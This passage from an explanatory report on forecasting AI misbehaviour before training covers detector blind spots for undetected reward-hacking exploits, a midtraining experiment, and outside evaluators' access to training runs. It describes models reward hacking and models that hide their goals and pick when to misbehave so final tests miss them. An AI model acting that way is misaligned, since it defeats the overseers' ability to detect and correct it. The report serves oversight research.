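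If true risk and prediction error each have a standard deviation of 10 points across recipes, the recipe with the lowest predicted risk out of 100 will typically score about 35 points below average. Its true risk will be only about 18 points below average, and prediction error accounts for the other half of the gap. The developer still does better than by choosing at random, and an overseer who knows both standard deviations can correct the score.

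A detector's blind spots are harder to correct for. Suppose that out of 1,000 training recipes, 970 would lead to hacks that the detector recognizes, 20 to no hacking, and 10 to an exploit that the detector misses. Even a perfect forecast of detectable hacking would give the last two groups equally good scores. Picking at random from those 30 recipes instead of from all 1,000 raises the chance of the hidden exploit from 1% to 33%.

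The correction also works only if new recipes resemble those used to measure the forecaster's errors, and they stop doing so if a developer keeps adjusting a recipe until its score improves. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a similar problem in current practice, where developers respond to bad behavior during training by fixing a grader, adding data or restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Each response can be reasonable, but together they amount to optimizing against whatever the developer is watching, such as the model's written reasoning.

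The remedy is to keep some evidence out of the search. Deng and colleagues chose problem orders by their simulated scores, then did real training runs with the winners, which gave them a measurement they had not used in the selection. That check is expensive on a frontier model, but smaller models or a second, independent forecaster could provide a weaker one. An overseer would also need a record of how the developer chose the recipe.

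### When later training changes the result

Developers train a frontier model in several stages, and a correct forecast for one stage may be little help in predicting how the released model behaves. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with midtraining, a stage between pretraining on general text and later training for particular skills. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 invented documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems that choose well-behaved actions, and another on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose harmful actions. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, and no safety training.

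On multiple-choice questions similar to the midtraining documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. The differences were smaller on textbook questions, which were less similar to the documents. The two midtrained copies scored similarly on five of seven sets of chat tests. On the other two, the copy trained on good behavior did better in a blackmail scenario, and the copy trained on bad behavior did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every set, both did at least as well as the copy without midtraining. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model works as an agent.

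OpenAI concludes that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear after reasoning training, though some remained on the multiple-choice questions. The experiment had only one run per condition, so the smaller differences could be chance. It also tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may be too few. Still, extrapolating from the multiple-choice questions to the agent tests would have given the wrong prediction.

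Suppose a forecaster predicts that one training stage will raise the share of harmful answers by 10 percentage points, give or take 2. If later training could preserve anywhere from none to all of that increase, the effect on the released model is between 0 and about 12 points, and most of the uncertainty comes from the later stages. Later training can also bring back behavior that an earlier stage suppressed, as when hacking returned in the PRIME experiments.

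With five training stages and three options for each, a developer who forecasts whole sequences has 243 to consider. Forecasting one stage at a time leaves only 15 options, and each forecast can start from the actual checkpoint, but the developer can't tell from the early forecasts whether the released model will be safe. A forecast for the planned recipe also no longer applies once the developer adds data or replaces a grader during the run.

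### Who could run the forecasts

At present, usually only the developer has everything needed to make a forecast. Outsiders can download the weights of open models, but often not their training data. For proprietary models, they can usually buy outputs but not gradients, activations or checkpoints.

In July 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside groups should assess whole training runs and not only finished models. Its main concern is a model that pursues its own goals and hides them. If the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is hard to interpret, tests of the final checkpoint will not expose it, but earlier checkpoints might. Apollo Research adds that developers have little commercial reason to look for such a problem, and that outsiders can't easily check a developer's own assurances. It proposes three kinds of assessment:

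- tests of intermediate checkpoints
- inspections of the training data, the reinforcement learning environments and the attempts the model made in them
- reviews of how the developer responded to problems during training

Checkpoints would let forecasters extrapolate and use PRIME's questions, and the data would let them make forecasts like those in AlignmentForecastBench. The reviews would show how much the developer had optimized against a forecaster. But the proposal covers training that has already happened, so it would not provide the recipe for a planned run, which a forecast before training needs.

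Since then, both Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators internal access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. It is unclear whether the access includes checkpoints, training data or planned training recipes.

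OpenAI's arrangements, which began in November, are narrower but more specific. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for a fourth group.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Checkpoints | Training data and records | Planned recipes |
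|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | selected ones | relevant data, records of interventions during training | not listed |
| METR | relevant ones from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | attempts and monitoring records from that run | not listed |
| Transluce | a handful of models, at least one of them internal | many transcripts from earlier training and test runs | not listed |
| Goodfire | model internals, for monitoring training runs | not specified | not listed |

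Apollo Research and METR could therefore try some of the extrapolation methods, at least on past runs. The terms don't list recipes for future runs. The evaluators might learn of these indirectly, since plans often circulate in internal messages and conversations, but they have limited access to both. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the approved list.

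A forecast could be harder to publish than to make. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and forecasts about a model that doesn't exist yet would presumably face similar limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. A forecast based on a secret training recipe would probably have to be published the same way.

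Apollo Research distinguishes between information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and information that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as details of an algorithm. Developers can protect the first kind by keeping it on their own computers and limiting how much of it leaves them. A planned recipe contains much of the second kind. To keep those details private, the evaluator could send the developer prompts for grading the data and receive only the scores. The dataset reader in AlignmentForecastBench could work this way, although Apollo Research expects that evaluators would need to see some raw data to improve the prompts. The evaluator would also have to check later that the developer had trained on the scored dataset.

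Apollo Research also suggests developing these methods on older training runs, where leaks would do less damage. The same runs could test forecasts without any new training. A developer would give an evaluator the recipe and perhaps the first checkpoints of an old run, then reveal the later checkpoints only after the evaluator had committed to a forecast of the model's behavior.
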